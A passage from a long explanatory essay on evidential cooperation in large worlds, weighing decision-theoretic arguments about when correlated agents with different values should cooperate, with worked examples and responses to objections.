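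Oesterheld answers that the two correlations have different sources. In the gum case a gene influences the choice, whereas copies choose alike because they go through the same reasoning, a correlation he suggests calling logical. A decision theory can count shared reasoning as a reason to act while ignoring shared genes. FDT and Spohn's theory both do this. Spohn would tell a smoker to keep smoking if a gene caused both her desire to smoke and her cancer, but not if the desire itself caused the cancer.

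On this answer, one can accept superrationality and still chew gum. The answer doesn't help EDT, because the evidential formula uses only the probability of the outcome given the act, wherever the correlation comes from. It also limits ECL. If we and some aliens both cooperate because natural selection gave us a similar taste for fairness, our resemblance is closer to a shared gene than to shared reasoning. On theories that ignore shared genes, only the part of the resemblance that comes from reasoning would count.

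Another response defends EDT by arguing that it recommends chewing. The gene presumably works by giving people an urge to chew. The people in the study didn't know its results, so their chewing was a sign of the urge. Someone who has read the study can notice whether she has the urge. If she decides to chew because the table shows that it is healthier, she learns nothing more about her genes from that decision. Oesterheld compares this to wet grass, which is no longer evidence of rain once one knows that the sprinkler was on. Her probability of having the gene is therefore the same whether or not she chews, so an evidential decision theorist will chew.

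This argument may also rule out cooperating with a copy of oneself. As Spohn explains, Ellery Eells used it to argue that even someone who follows evidential decision theory should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The common cause of the prediction and the choice can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If she already knows what those are, her choice gives her no further information about the prediction. By the same reasoning, a player who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing about her copy by cooperating, so she should defect.

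But a player can know her beliefs and desires without yet knowing what they will lead her to decide. When she reaches a decision, she also learns what her copy will decide by the same reasoning, but she learns nothing about a gene that affects only her urges. So an evidential decision theorist can both chew gum and cooperate with her copy, provided she has to deliberate to discover her own decision.

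EDT would still give bad advice if the gene made people more easily persuaded by arguments for chewing gum. An evidential decision theorist's conclusion about whether to chew would then be evidence about her genes, so she would give up gum. Oesterheld says only that she may chew, depending on how the gene works. Realistic medical cases are therefore not much of a problem for EDT, but someone can always invent a case in which it gives bad advice.

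### What a causal decision theorist can commit to

Causal decision theorists can have reason to cooperate with copies if they think about it early enough. Oesterheld imagines that a perfect predictor, Omega, tells someone that she will play the donation game tomorrow against nineteen copies of herself, which Omega will make tonight. The payouts are a thousand times the usual ones. If she does nothing, she and her copies will all reason causally tomorrow, defect, and get $5,000 each.

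Today, however, she can still affect all twenty players, because the copies will inherit whatever state of mind she is in tonight. Omega has left her a book on how to commit oneself to any action by self-hypnosis. If she uses it to commit to cooperating, she causes all twenty to cooperate, and each gets $38,000. CDT itself therefore gives her a reason to stop deciding as a causal decision theorist in tomorrow's game. Rather than commit separately before every such game, she could adopt a general rule of doing whatever she would earlier have committed herself to do.

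Her commitment affects only copies of her made after she commits. Aliens who already exist or who later evolve independently inherit nothing from her. She cannot causally influence whether they cooperate, so she has no causal reason to cooperate with them.

If the many-worlds interpretation is true, a causal decision theorist can influence somewhat more agents, because a commitment she makes now carries over to her near copies in every branch that splits off later. Oesterheld concludes that a weaker version of his argument applies even to causal decision theorists.

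It is much weaker, since her near copies in recent branches share her values. Over thirty years, someone might develop quite different values in different branches, and a commitment to help those later selves could then be worth making. But it would never cover agents with a separate evolutionary history, who probably account for most of the variety in values that ECL depends on.

### Betting on evidential decision theory

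MacAskill, Oesterheld, Treutlein and their colleagues argue that altruists in a large world have reason to follow EDT even if they think CDT is probably right. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The other holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise, it is empty.

For an evidential decision theorist, taking only the second box saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation, while taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so taking one box is better by 8.8 lives. For a causal decision theorist, taking both boxes is better by one life.

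Suppose the agent has 99% confidence in CDT and 1% in EDT. If she weights the stakes under each theory by her confidence in it, one-boxing gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both boxes.

If agents elsewhere face the same choice, and her taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so, then each agent adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes on EDT. On CDT they add nothing, because she cannot affect them. With 1,025 of these agents, the stakes on EDT reach 99 lives. Weighted by her 1% credence in EDT, that is 0.99 lives, which exactly balances the causal side. With any more agents, she should take one box, even though she is 99% sure that EDT is wrong.

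The argument works only for altruists, since a selfish person does not care how many lives distant agents save. It also assumes that a rational agent should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this assumption with a case in which an agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box is certainly empty, and the second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. A causal decision theorist is indifferent, because adding an empty box changes nothing. On EDT, taking both boxes costs $980,000 in expectation. Even someone who is 90% confident in CDT loses nothing by taking only the second box, and it would be odd to tell her that her remaining doubts don't matter.

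One objection is that we cannot compare the stakes under different theories. This is a serious problem in ethics, where a theory about consequences and a theory about duties may have no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues reply that CDT and EDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so an agent can apply both to the same values, and a life saved is worth the same to her under either theory.

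This common scale does not guarantee that EDT wins. To show this, they describe someone whose evil twin always makes the same choice as she does but gives the proceeds to a cause that undoes her good work. The sums in his problem are half the size of hers, so he cuts the stakes on EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes remain $10,000. But they expect such cases to be rare once very many agents are involved, so in practice an altruist who accepts their scale will nearly always side with EDT.

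The argument requires very little confidence in EDT, which is harder to accept. With a billion correlated agents in the example above, the evidential stakes are about 88 million lives, so a credence of about one in 88 million would be enough. In an infinite universe, any credence above zero is enough under the method MacAskill and colleagues use to compare acts there. Some philosophers would rather act on whichever theory they find most likely and ignore the rest, and MacAskill and colleagues can't rule this out. They also admit that one can doubt a rule for hedging between decision theories, which calls for a further rule, and so on without end. They leave open whether people should hedge at all, and argue only about what follows if they should.

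However, few people who know the debate need such extreme numbers. At 10% confidence in EDT, the two sides of the example are almost equal (0.88 against 0.90) even before the agent counts anyone else. The survey suggests that 10% is modest, since a fifth of specialists favour one-boxing. The extreme cases are a good reason to doubt hedging as a universal rule, but a weaker reason to ignore a theory one finds fairly plausible.

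Another way to resist is to give EDT no credence. A forum post argues for this under the title *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence*. Its example is XOR blackmail, which MIRI's *New paper* (2017) also presents as a failure of EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter saying that he wrote because either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is a sure sign that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

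One commenter replied that if a single wrong answer were enough to dismiss a decision theory, we might have none left. More directly, MacAskill and colleagues point out in the original paper that their argument works equally well for someone unsure between CDT and FDT, and a functional decision theorist would refuse to pay. The termite case may be a good reason to prefer FDT to EDT, but it doesn't support CDT.

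A more basic limitation for ECL is that the wager gives an altruist a reason to act on EDT but does not show that EDT favours cooperation with distant agents. In the cure example, every correlated agent who takes one box saves lives, which the altruist welcomes. But in ECL, if her choice is linked mainly to the choices of agents who share her values, the larger stakes are a reason to defect.

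## How strong must the link between decisions be?

For someone who follows EDT, a faint correlation with one other agent is rarely enough reason to cooperate, but a faint correlation with a billion agents may be, though only if their total help grows with their number.

### One partner

Suppose two players can each pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. Each player's expected payoffs are:

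- P(C|C) × *b* − *c* if she cooperates;
- P(C|D) × *b* if she defects.

Cooperating is better when *b* × [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] is greater than *c*. Dividing both sides by the decision correlation gives the threshold:

*b* > *c* / [P(C|C) − P(C|D)]

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation is 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. A player who gives up $3 should therefore cooperate if the other player gets more than $5. Between exact copies, any benefit greater than the cost is enough. At a correlation of 0.01, the benefit must be more than a hundred times the cost.

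In *Three reasons to cooperate*, Christiano (2022) imagines two civilisations that meet once, through a wormhole, and each choose one person to play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating gives a player a 1% chance of dying, while defecting gives the other player a 2% chance of dying. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own risk only if the correlation between the two choices is above 0.5. Christiano thinks the correlation is probably not zero but could be extremely small, partly because the players have already seen how other people behave in such dilemmas.

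A long record of past choices would not reveal the strength of the link either. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents make the same decision every time, the record shows no correlation, because neither agent's choice ever varies. The correlation that matters is in the beliefs of someone who does not yet know what either agent will do. If she sees one cooperate, she should expect the other to cooperate too.

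### Many partners

In the donation game, one cooperator benefits all the other players at once. If there are *N* others and the decision correlation with each is *d*, a player who cooperates should expect *N* × *d* more of them to cooperate than if she defects. Each of them gives her *b*, so cooperating pays when *N* × *d* × *b* > *c*, or

*d* > *c* / (*N* × *b*)

If a gift costs the giver $5 and provides $2 to each of 19 others, the threshold is 5/38, or about 0.13. With 199 others it falls to about 0.013, and with a million others to 0.0000025.

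In a larger example, Oesterheld supposes that our cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, so we should expect ten million more cooperators. He notes that decision theorists make a similar point about large elections. One vote almost never changes the result, but a voter's decision to turn out may be evidence that many people like her will turn out too.

Most agents in a large world have probably never thought about evidential cooperation. Oesterheld supposes that the decisions of 99.99% of them do not correlate with ours at all. Some of these agents may be free riders, who benefit from our cooperation and give nothing back. Uncorrelated agents are just as likely to cooperate whether we cooperate or defect, so the benefit we expect from them is the same either way and does not affect our decision.

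If only 100 of the million others in the game (0.01%) make choices that correlate with the player's, she should cooperate when her correlation with each of them is above 5/200, or 0.025. Her cooperation also gives $2 to each of the other 999,900, at no extra cost to her. Free riders would matter if her help were limited and she could not tell them from cooperators, because some of it would then go to them instead.

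### When help has to be divided

Oesterheld also works out a case in which each agent can help only a few others. There are *n* agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated, and each has two options:

- produce *b* units of utility for her own values;
- produce *b*′ units for each of *k* cooperators chosen at random.

If everyone chooses the first option, each agent gets *b*. If everyone chooses the second, any given agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being among those whom a particular cooperator helps. There are *n* cooperators, so she expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*′ = *k* × *b*′. She should therefore help others if

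*k* × *b*′ > *b*

For example, an agent who could produce 10 units for herself should instead produce 4 units for each of three others, because the total is 12. If she can help only one other agent, she should do so whenever she can produce more for that agent's values than for her own. Her own values therefore get no priority. This is a much stronger conclusion than that she should give some weight to distant agents.

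The result depends on assumptions that Oesterheld calls unrealistic. It assumes that the correlations are perfect and that all the agents face exactly the same decision. It also assumes that they can all benefit equally from what happens elsewhere, that we can compare one agent's units of utility with another's, and that their goals are independent, so helping one agent is neutral for the rest on average.

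If the decision correlation is *d* instead of 1, an agent's cooperation is evidence of about *n* × *d* more cooperators, each with a *k*/*n* chance of helping her. The condition becomes approximately *d* × *k* × *b*′ > *b*. The number of agents, *n*, cancels out because a larger world has more cooperators but also more agents for them to help. At a correlation of 0.01, the total help, *k* × *b*′, must therefore be worth more than a hundred times what the agent gives up, however large the world is.

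Oesterheld says that many weak correlations have similar implications to a few strong ones. This is true here only if each act of help benefits many agents, so many agents must share each value system, a condition his example leaves out. If they do, someone who creates a happy society benefits everyone, anywhere, who wants such societies to exist, much as a cooperator in the donation game benefits all the other players at once.

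### Is it Pascal's mugging?

Many people are suspicious of multiplying a very small number by a very large one. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises someone a fantastic reward tomorrow if she hands over her wallet today. However little she believes him, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that she can discount his offer if there are many other, symmetric chances of reward to set against it.

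Oesterheld replies that the mugger's victim will almost certainly get nothing, whereas someone who cooperates in a large world will probably gain. He compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if each of a billion agents has an independent 1% chance of cooperating because of whatever makes us cooperate, the number who do so will almost certainly be within 10,000 of ten million.

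This reply depends on the chances being nearly independent. In *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a companion to their explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), Nguyen and Aldred accept that ECL would be a Pascal's mugging for someone who thinks she very likely influences none of the agents but has a small chance of influencing all of them. But they doubt that anyone would think this unless she was already very confident in CDT.

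However, someone can reject CDT and still have doubts that apply to all the agents at once. Perhaps decisions about such strange questions depend on small details of how a mind works, so that only near copies correlate. If so, this is true of all billion agents. In a comment below the FAQ, a reader who agrees that ECL is not Pascalian still objects that, in general, the law of large numbers applies only after we have fixed the factors that all the cases share.

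Suppose there is a 10% chance that the decisions of agents like us correlate at all across different values. If they do, our cooperating makes each of a billion agents ten percentage points more likely to cooperate. If they don't, it makes no difference to any of them. The average increase is still one percentage point per agent, so we should still expect ten million more cooperators. But now there is a 90% chance of no extra cooperators and a 10% chance of about a hundred million. Adding more agents would increase the hundred million, but the chance of no extra cooperators would stay at 90%.

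Oesterheld's reply therefore answers doubts about particular agents, but not doubts about whether the correlation exists. Still, a 10% chance that it exists is far higher than the chance that the mugger is honest, and people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 10%. Someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion would be in the position of the mugger's victim, and a larger world would not help her. Whether ECL is a Pascal's mugging thus depends on how plausible one finds the correlation.

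### Could cooperating make others defect?

So far, we have assumed that every correlation is positive or zero. If our decision were negatively correlated with some agents' decisions, our cooperating would be evidence that those agents defect, and we would lose their help as well as what we gave up.

Oesterheld finds negative correlation implausible for most agents. Suppose we think that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learn that one of them, chosen at random, does. We would naturally raise our estimate slightly. If that agent's decision were negatively correlated with the others', we would have to lower our estimate. A few agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but he sees no reason why evolution would make them common.

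An agent also could not gain by turning herself into such an eccentric. To become one, she would need to find out what the others were doing and cooperate whenever they defected. If she always defected instead, her choice would not correlate with anyone's. And if her decisions correlated with the others' before the change, her decision to change would be evidence that they were changing too.

Negative correlation also has a mathematical limit. Let a variable be 1 if an agent cooperates and 0 if she defects. If she cooperates with probability *p*, the variable's variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. The covariance of two agents' choices is positive if they tend to match and negative if they tend to differ. It equals the decision correlation multiplied by the first agent's *p*(1 − *p*).

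Oesterheld states a lower bound on the average covariance among *n* agents. It follows from the variance of the total number of cooperators:

1. This variance equals the sum of the *n* individual variances plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different agents.
2. A variance cannot be negative, so the covariances must add up to at least minus the sum of the individual variances.
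3. The individual variances add up to at most *n*/4, so the covariances add up to at least −*n*/4.
4. Dividing by the number of pairs gives an average covariance of at least −1/(4(*n* − 1)).

For two agents the lower bound is −1/4, which they reach if each is equally likely to cooperate or defect and they always do the opposite of each other. For three it is −1/8. Three agents cannot all do the opposite of each other, because if A always differs from B, and B from C, then A and C always match. For a billion agents the lower bound is practically zero. The average can be as high as +1/4 however many agents there are.

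If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, the bound means that, on average, one agent's cooperating is evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among all the others combined. It can be evidence of as many as *n* − 1 more. Oesterheld tentatively suggests that we should therefore act as if positive correlations dominate, because otherwise our choice is evidence of only a small difference in how many others cooperate. He adds that the argument may not work, depending on how likely we think different patterns of covariance are.

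The average covariance also doesn't show how any particular agent's decisions correlate with the others'. If one agent always did the opposite of a billion others who all acted alike, she would be perfectly negatively correlated with each of them, yet the average could still be close to its maximum. Oesterheld addresses this by assuming that we are not special in this way.

His assumption allows a world in which every agent is in the same position. Suppose the agents form two equal camps, and everyone in one camp always does the opposite of everyone in the other. If each camp is equally likely to be the one that cooperates, the average covariance is exactly at the lower bound. With a billion agents, that bound is almost zero, yet each agent is perfectly negatively correlated with half of the others. If each camp had its own values, an agent who cooperated would learn that everyone who shared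 her values was making the same sacrifice and that everyone who could help her in return was defecting.

We have no reason to expect anything so extreme. But cooperating can be a mistake even if no correlation is negative. If we cooperate, that is evidence that agents who share our values will also cooperate, and so give up gains for those values. The thresholds above leave out this loss. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, an agent can produce $1 for her values by defecting. Her defecting is also evidence that others who share her values will defect, which is worth another $20 to those values, so she forgoes about $21 by cooperating. Cooperating is worth about $30, so it is still the better choice, but only because Nguyen and Aldred assume that her correlation with agents who share her values is at most twice her correlation with everyone else.

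## Are our decisions linked to those of agents with different values?

Cooperating is worthwhile only if the help we should then expect from agents with other values outweighs what agents with our own values give up. Premise 3 therefore requires that our decisions correlate strongly enough with those of agents with other values, relative to how strongly they correlate with those of agents who share our values.

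### Comparing two correlations

Treutlein states this condition for agents of different types, where a type is a value system together with a situation and a set of options. Each type has a default plan, α, on which it pursues only its own values, and a compromise plan, β. Take an agent of type *t*. Let p(t′|t) be the probability she gives to another agent's being of type *t*′, and let u(t′, α) be the utility that an agent of type *t*′ produces for her values under plan α. If there are *n* agents, she expects the default plan to give her

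EU(α) = u(t, α) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′, α)

The sum covers every type, including her own. The term before it is what she produces for herself, which is negligible when *n* is very large. Comparing EU(β) with EU(α), and moving her own type to the right-hand side, she does at least as well under the compromise when

Σ p(t′|t) × [u(t′, β) − u(t′, α)] ≥ p(t|t) × [u(t, α) − u(t, β)]

where the sum now leaves out her own type. The left side is what she gains when other types compromise, and the right side is what she loses when agents of her own type do. (The summary of Treutlein's paper prints the two terms in the left-hand bracket the other way round, which would count help as a loss.) If she is certain that everyone is of her own type, p(t|t) is 1, the left side is zero, and she has nobody to trade with.

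This version assumes that everyone follows the same plan. To allow for weaker links, Treutlein suggests including doubts about similarity in the probabilities, so that agents who probably don't reason like the decision-maker count for less. In a simple case, this means multiplying each group's size by the correlation between its members' decisions and the decision-maker's.

Suppose a million agents share our values. Each is ten percentage points more likely to cooperate if we do, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit of what we want. We should then expect to lose 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100,000 units through them. Another billion agents have other values, and each of them who cooperates produces 0.05 units for ours. What we should do depends on our correlation with the billion:

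| Correlation with agents who have other values | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Defect |
| 0.002 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Equal |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 100,000 | Cooperate |

We break even when our correlation with agents who have different values is 0.002, a fiftieth of our correlation with agents who share our values. If both correlations were a hundred times weaker, the gains and losses would shrink equally, so the break-even ratio would still be one fiftieth. In the donation game, a weak correlation with enough strangers was sufficient because nobody shared anyone else's goals. Here it is sufficient only if our correlation with agents who share our values is also weak.

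The example also leaves out what the billion gain. When they compromise, others who share their values do too, so they lose by it just as we do, and the compromise has to benefit them overall as well. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when two groups can both benefit. Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Far away, Bob wants staples, and either item costs him $6. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make only one paperclip for each staple he gives up.

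Let *l* be what a member of each group gives up by cooperating, and *g* what each group gains from one cooperator in the other. Let c_AB be how much more likely Alice thinks a staple maximiser is to cooperate if she does, c_AA the same for another paperclip maximiser, and c_BA and c_BB Bob's estimates of his influence on Alice's group and his own. If there are n_A agents like Alice and n_B like Bob, then:

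- Alice's group gains if n_B × c_AB × g_A > n_A × c_AA × l_A;
- Bob's group gains if n_A × c_BA × g_B > n_B × c_BB × l_B.

Multiplying the two conditions cancels the numbers of agents:

(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B) / (l_A × l_B) > 1

A mutually beneficial deal requires only this if either side can adjust how much it gives. The smaller group may have to accept worse terms, but its size does not exclude it from the deal.

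With correlations of 0.1 between the groups and 0.2 within them, the left side is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If Alice and Bob were the only two agents, it would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, and no deal could benefit them both. In the two-agent case, Alice is certain to bear the whole loss if she cooperates. In a large world, nearly all of the loss comes from other agents who share her values, and they are only 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she does.

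Finnveden expects the fraction made up of correlations to be below 1 in any reasonable situation, because agents should correlate more with those who are more like them, but has no proof. If the correlation across values is a tenth of the correlation within them on both sides, the fraction is 1/100. In an even deal, each side must then give the other more than ten times what it gives up. The suffering reducer and the art lover in the first section could each provide 100 units by giving up 1, so they could still cooperate if the correlation across values were slightly more than a hundredth of the correlation within them.

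### The case for a link across values

Oesterheld argues that how an agent makes decisions is largely independent of what she wants. For example, a paperclip maximiser can follow EDT as well as a philanthropist can, because EDT doesn't specify a utility function. Both can ask whether to give weight to the values of agents who reason as they do, and this question doesn't refer to their particular goals. If they answer it by reasoning alone, they should tend to reach the same answer, as schoolchildren do when they divide 507 by 13 in Hofstadter's example.

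Oesterheld also explains why an agent cannot use her particular goals to make an exception for herself. A player called Dennis would do best if everyone adopted the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But he wants the exception because it serves his own goals, and a player called Dana has the same reason to want one for herself. If he defects for this reason, he should expect her to defect too.

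These arguments show that agents with very different values can reason alike, but not how often they do. Some value systems may attract people who like abstract arguments, and others may attract people who distrust them. In their FAQ on LessWrong, Nguyen and Aldred allow that decision-makers may fall into several clusters, with decisions correlated within each cluster but not between clusters. If every cluster contained a wide mix of values, its members could still cooperate with one another, and ECL would just involve fewer agents. But if the members of each cluster all shared the same values, they would have nobody to trade with.

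Experiments on people provide a little evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, starting with Shafir and Tversky's, players cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew it, whether the other had cooperated or defected. They may have treated their own choice as evidence of the other's. But perhaps they didn't think through either case, and so didn't notice that they would defect in both. Or not knowing may have led them to ask what would be best for the pair, which seems pointless once they know what the other player chose.

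All three explanations fit the figures. Even if the evidential one is right, the experiments show only that people believe their choices are linked, not that they are. Each player wanted her own payoff, so any link between the players' choices existed despite their different goals. But the players were all human, and distant agents may have much less in common with us.

### Which description of an act matters?

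Whether an act is evidence that agents with different values will help us can depend on how we describe it. Suppose our suffering reducer pays for a museum because distant art lovers would value it. If we describe her act as "helping someone else's values", the matching act for an art lover is to pay for a hospital. If we describe it as "paying for art", the matching act is to pay for a museum, which an art lover who defected would do anyway.

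Oesterheld solves this by looking at the agent's reasons. In his example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it, and Bob later hurts his left arm. Anna wanted to stop the bleeding, so her act is evidence about what other people do when they want to stop bleeding. It gives us no reason to expect Bob to bandage his right arm. Likewise, if the suffering reducer pays for the museum because ECL persuaded her, her decision is evidence about other agents whom ECL might persuade, but not about people who reject the argument or have never heard of it.

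This rules out "paying for art" as the relevant description, but not how detailed the right description should be. The suffering reducer's decision also depended on what the museum would cost her own cause, what she guessed art lovers want, and how much she trusts long philosophical arguments. Another suffering reducer probably shares more of these reasons than an art lover does. The more of these reasons affected her decision, the more evidence it gives her about other suffering reducers' decisions compared with everyone else's.

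Oesterheld compares this to a familiar problem in Kant's ethics. Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could want everyone to follow, but nobody has a precise method for identifying the principle behind an act. Oesterheld is more hopeful about correlations, because a full theory of how to form beliefs and make decisions would determine them, though no such theory exists yet.

Distant agents also have different options, so it may be unclear what would count as doing the same thing. Finnveden proposes treating the use of a certain decision procedure as the act that correlates. Agents who use this procedure look for a joint policy that specifies what each agent should do and that they all expect to be better than pursuing only their own values. The policy should also divide the gains fairly and be one that others would naturally arrive at.

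Two agents can follow the same procedure and still act quite differently. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks that if they follow the procedure, the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow it too. The procedure might recommend that Alice pay her $1 and Bob send $2.33. Alice then expects to gain 0.5 × 2.33 − 1, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 2.33, both of which are about $0.17.

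Finnveden admits that the agents have to guess one another's beliefs, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and that they may prefer some other scheme that benefits them more. Finnveden also says it is unclear whether our following a rough version of the procedure would be evidence that far more sophisticated agents follow a refined one.

Nguyen and Aldred put their hopes in a simpler act, committing to do one's best from now on for the combined values of the agents one cooperates with. They are optimistic that this is possible, that many agents would think of it, and that those who consider it are in fairly similar situations, even if their other options differ.

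A commenter on the same LessWrong page replies that intending to do something does not make one's future self do it. If he later has a chance to help many other value systems by partly sacrificing his own, he will decide then, based on the details, and his choice will be evidence about agents who face similar cases. He doubts that it would also show that he had really committed earlier. He could try to become more generous by spending time with people who have other values, but fewer distant agents face the same choice when the step is more specific.

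The objection is serious for people, because they are bad at making binding commitments, but it doesn't remove the link altogether. If someone makes the generous choice because she accepts ECL, agents with other values can still share that reason, even if their situations differ from hers. But without a binding commitment, the details of her situation matter, and many of them concern her own values.

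### Do we correlate only with near copies?

Oesterheld is sceptical of the worry that our decisions correlate only with those of very close copies of us, who mostly share our values. He argues that agents with very different minds could all follow EDT.

DiGiovanni makes a stronger argument, that our decisions are more closely linked to those of agents who share our values, whether or not those agents are copies of us. He concludes that ECL may not be able to guide the decisions of humans or early AI systems, and probably not those of advanced superintelligences either. In a later note, he wrote that his case "basically holds up".

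Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues for much the same conclusion, although he thinks DiGiovanni makes the case better. He wrote the post in 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two agents' decisions are linked only if they have compatible decision theories, form beliefs from evidence in nearly the same way, and have seen compatible evidence.
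2. People form beliefs in a messy and unstable way. Someone who hears the same argument on two different days may respond differently because of her mood or because of who is speaking. Even her own decisions on those two days may not be linked.
3. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence for agents with separate origins to meet all the conditions. Likewise, when two animals look and behave exactly alike, common ancestry is a likelier explanation than separate evolution.
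4. Whatever makes two agents' decisions alike is therefore likely to make their values alike too, so most of the agents linked to us roughly share our values.
5. Any others became linked to us by some narrow and unpredictable route, so we cannot tell what they want.

Buhler treats a link as something that either exists or doesn't. In an *Appendix* to an earlier post, he shows that uncertainty about such a link works like a partial correlation. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *e* that Bob's decision is linked to hers, and that otherwise he cooperates with probability *q*. Then:

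- P(C|C) = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *q*
- P(C|D) = (1 − *e*) × *q*

The difference is *e*. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Alice should then cooperate if *e* is above 1/3, regardless of *q*, because cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 3, whatever he does. In games where these amounts depend on what the other player does, *q* can matter too. If a lone defector gets 5, the threshold is between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on *q*.

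Steps 1 and 2 therefore amount to the claim that decision correlations are very small. In a large world, this is not enough to defeat ECL, because weak links with agents who share our values also reduce what we lose by cooperating. Having more linked agents would not make up for a tiny proportion with different values, since the losses grow along with the gains, though Buhler suggests in passing that an enormous number might. His argument depends on step 4, the claim that the links we have are mostly with agents who share our values.

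Our decisions are very plausibly linked to those of near copies of us, who share our values. But most agents who share our values are probably not near copies. Someone who wants to reduce suffering shares that aim with agents who evolved on other planets, but those agents may reason no more like her than aliens who value art instead do.

Suppose that only 1,000 of the million agents with our values in the earlier example are near copies who always do what we do. The other 999,000 correlate with us at 0.001, the same as the billion agents with other values. If we cooperate, we should expect to lose 1,000 units through the near copies and 999 through the rest of the million, but gain 50,000 through the agents with other values. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as our correlation with everyone except the near copies is above about 0.00002. Near copies therefore undermine the case for cooperating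 only if they make up a large enough share of the agents with our values, or if our correlation with everyone else is close to zero.

DiGiovanni's conclusion would be more damaging, because it applies to everyone who shares our values. It is also plausible. To decide whether to cooperate, an agent has to estimate what her values would lose and gain. Agents with the same values and similar options have similar estimates to make, so they will tend to agree even if they have little else in common, while an agent with other values has to weigh different things.

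How much DiGiovanni's objection matters may depend on how close the decision is. If cooperating would benefit nearly every value system enormously, agents will reach the same answer despite their different estimates. If the gains are modest, small differences in their estimates could change the answer, and agents with the same values are more likely to share estimates. The correlation between agents with different values may therefore be weakest when the gains are modest, which is also when cooperation depends on it most. This reply limits the objection to fairly close decisions but doesn't refute it, since nobody has shown that the decisions we actually face are clear-cut.

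Another commenter on LessWrong points out that thinking about ECL can itself break the link between our decisions and another agent's. If we resemble her except that we are considering ECL and she isn't, our decision to cooperate may be no evidence about hers. The relevant correlations are therefore those between agents who are reasoning about ECL. This restriction excludes many potential partners, but it also excludes agents who share our values and have never considered ECL. It weakens the case for cooperation only if it excludes a larger proportion of the potential partners than of the agents who share our values.

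### Is there a correct answer?

There may be no fact of the matter about how strongly two decisions correlate. Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's code, but the code is too complicated for either to work out what the other will do. Alice notices that their structures are similar and concludes that Bob will probably cooperate if she does and defect if she defects.

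She can test only the prediction about the action she takes. If she defects, she may learn what Bob did, but she will never learn whether she was right about what would follow if she cooperated. Experience therefore does little to correct such predictions. Two agents could agree about everything they can check, including all of mathematics, and still assign different values to P(C|C) and P(C|D).

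This could stop them from cooperating even if they both want to. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to cooperate. Her rules of thumb suggest that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's own rules of thumb would have led him to cooperate in response, but without her commitment he doesn't cooperate either. Neither has seen a prediction turn out false, so neither has any reason to change. They could test their beliefs by occasionally cooperating at random, but agents who already cooperate would have to test theirs by sometimes defecting at random, which could end their cooperation.

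Distant agents are in a worse position because they never see each other's choices. Seeing them would not solve the problem, since our own choice would then give us little further evidence about theirs. A later section discusses this difficulty.

Oesterheld thinks it probably makes sense to speak of correct correlations, but he accepts that they may depend on an agent's priors, the beliefs she holds before seeing any evidence. If reasonable agents can have different priors, they can disagree about correlations indefinitely.

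This alone is not a reason to ignore our own estimates. EDT relies on an agent's own probabilities, and some estimates are clearly better than others. For example, someone who thought her choice was no evidence about an exact copy's choice would be mistaken, even if she never played against a copy. When agents are less alike, we can look at how often similar people make similar choices.

The disagreement matters more for ECL because the other side has to reach the same conclusion. In Finnveden's condition, Alice's estimate of her influence on Bob's group can differ from Bob's estimate of his influence on hers. If Bob's estimate is too low, he will defect, however strong Alice thinks the link is. If she can foresee this, she should lower her own estimate.

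Agents who share our values may also disagree with us about correlations, which would reduce our losses from cooperating as well as our gains. The disagreement counts against cooperating only if these agents are more likely than others to share our priors and rules of thumb. Near copies of us surely are. For other agents who share our values, we would need to know whether agents with the same values usually reason in the same way, and we can only look for evidence of this in minds from Earth.

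## How does it differ from trade and from moral compromise?

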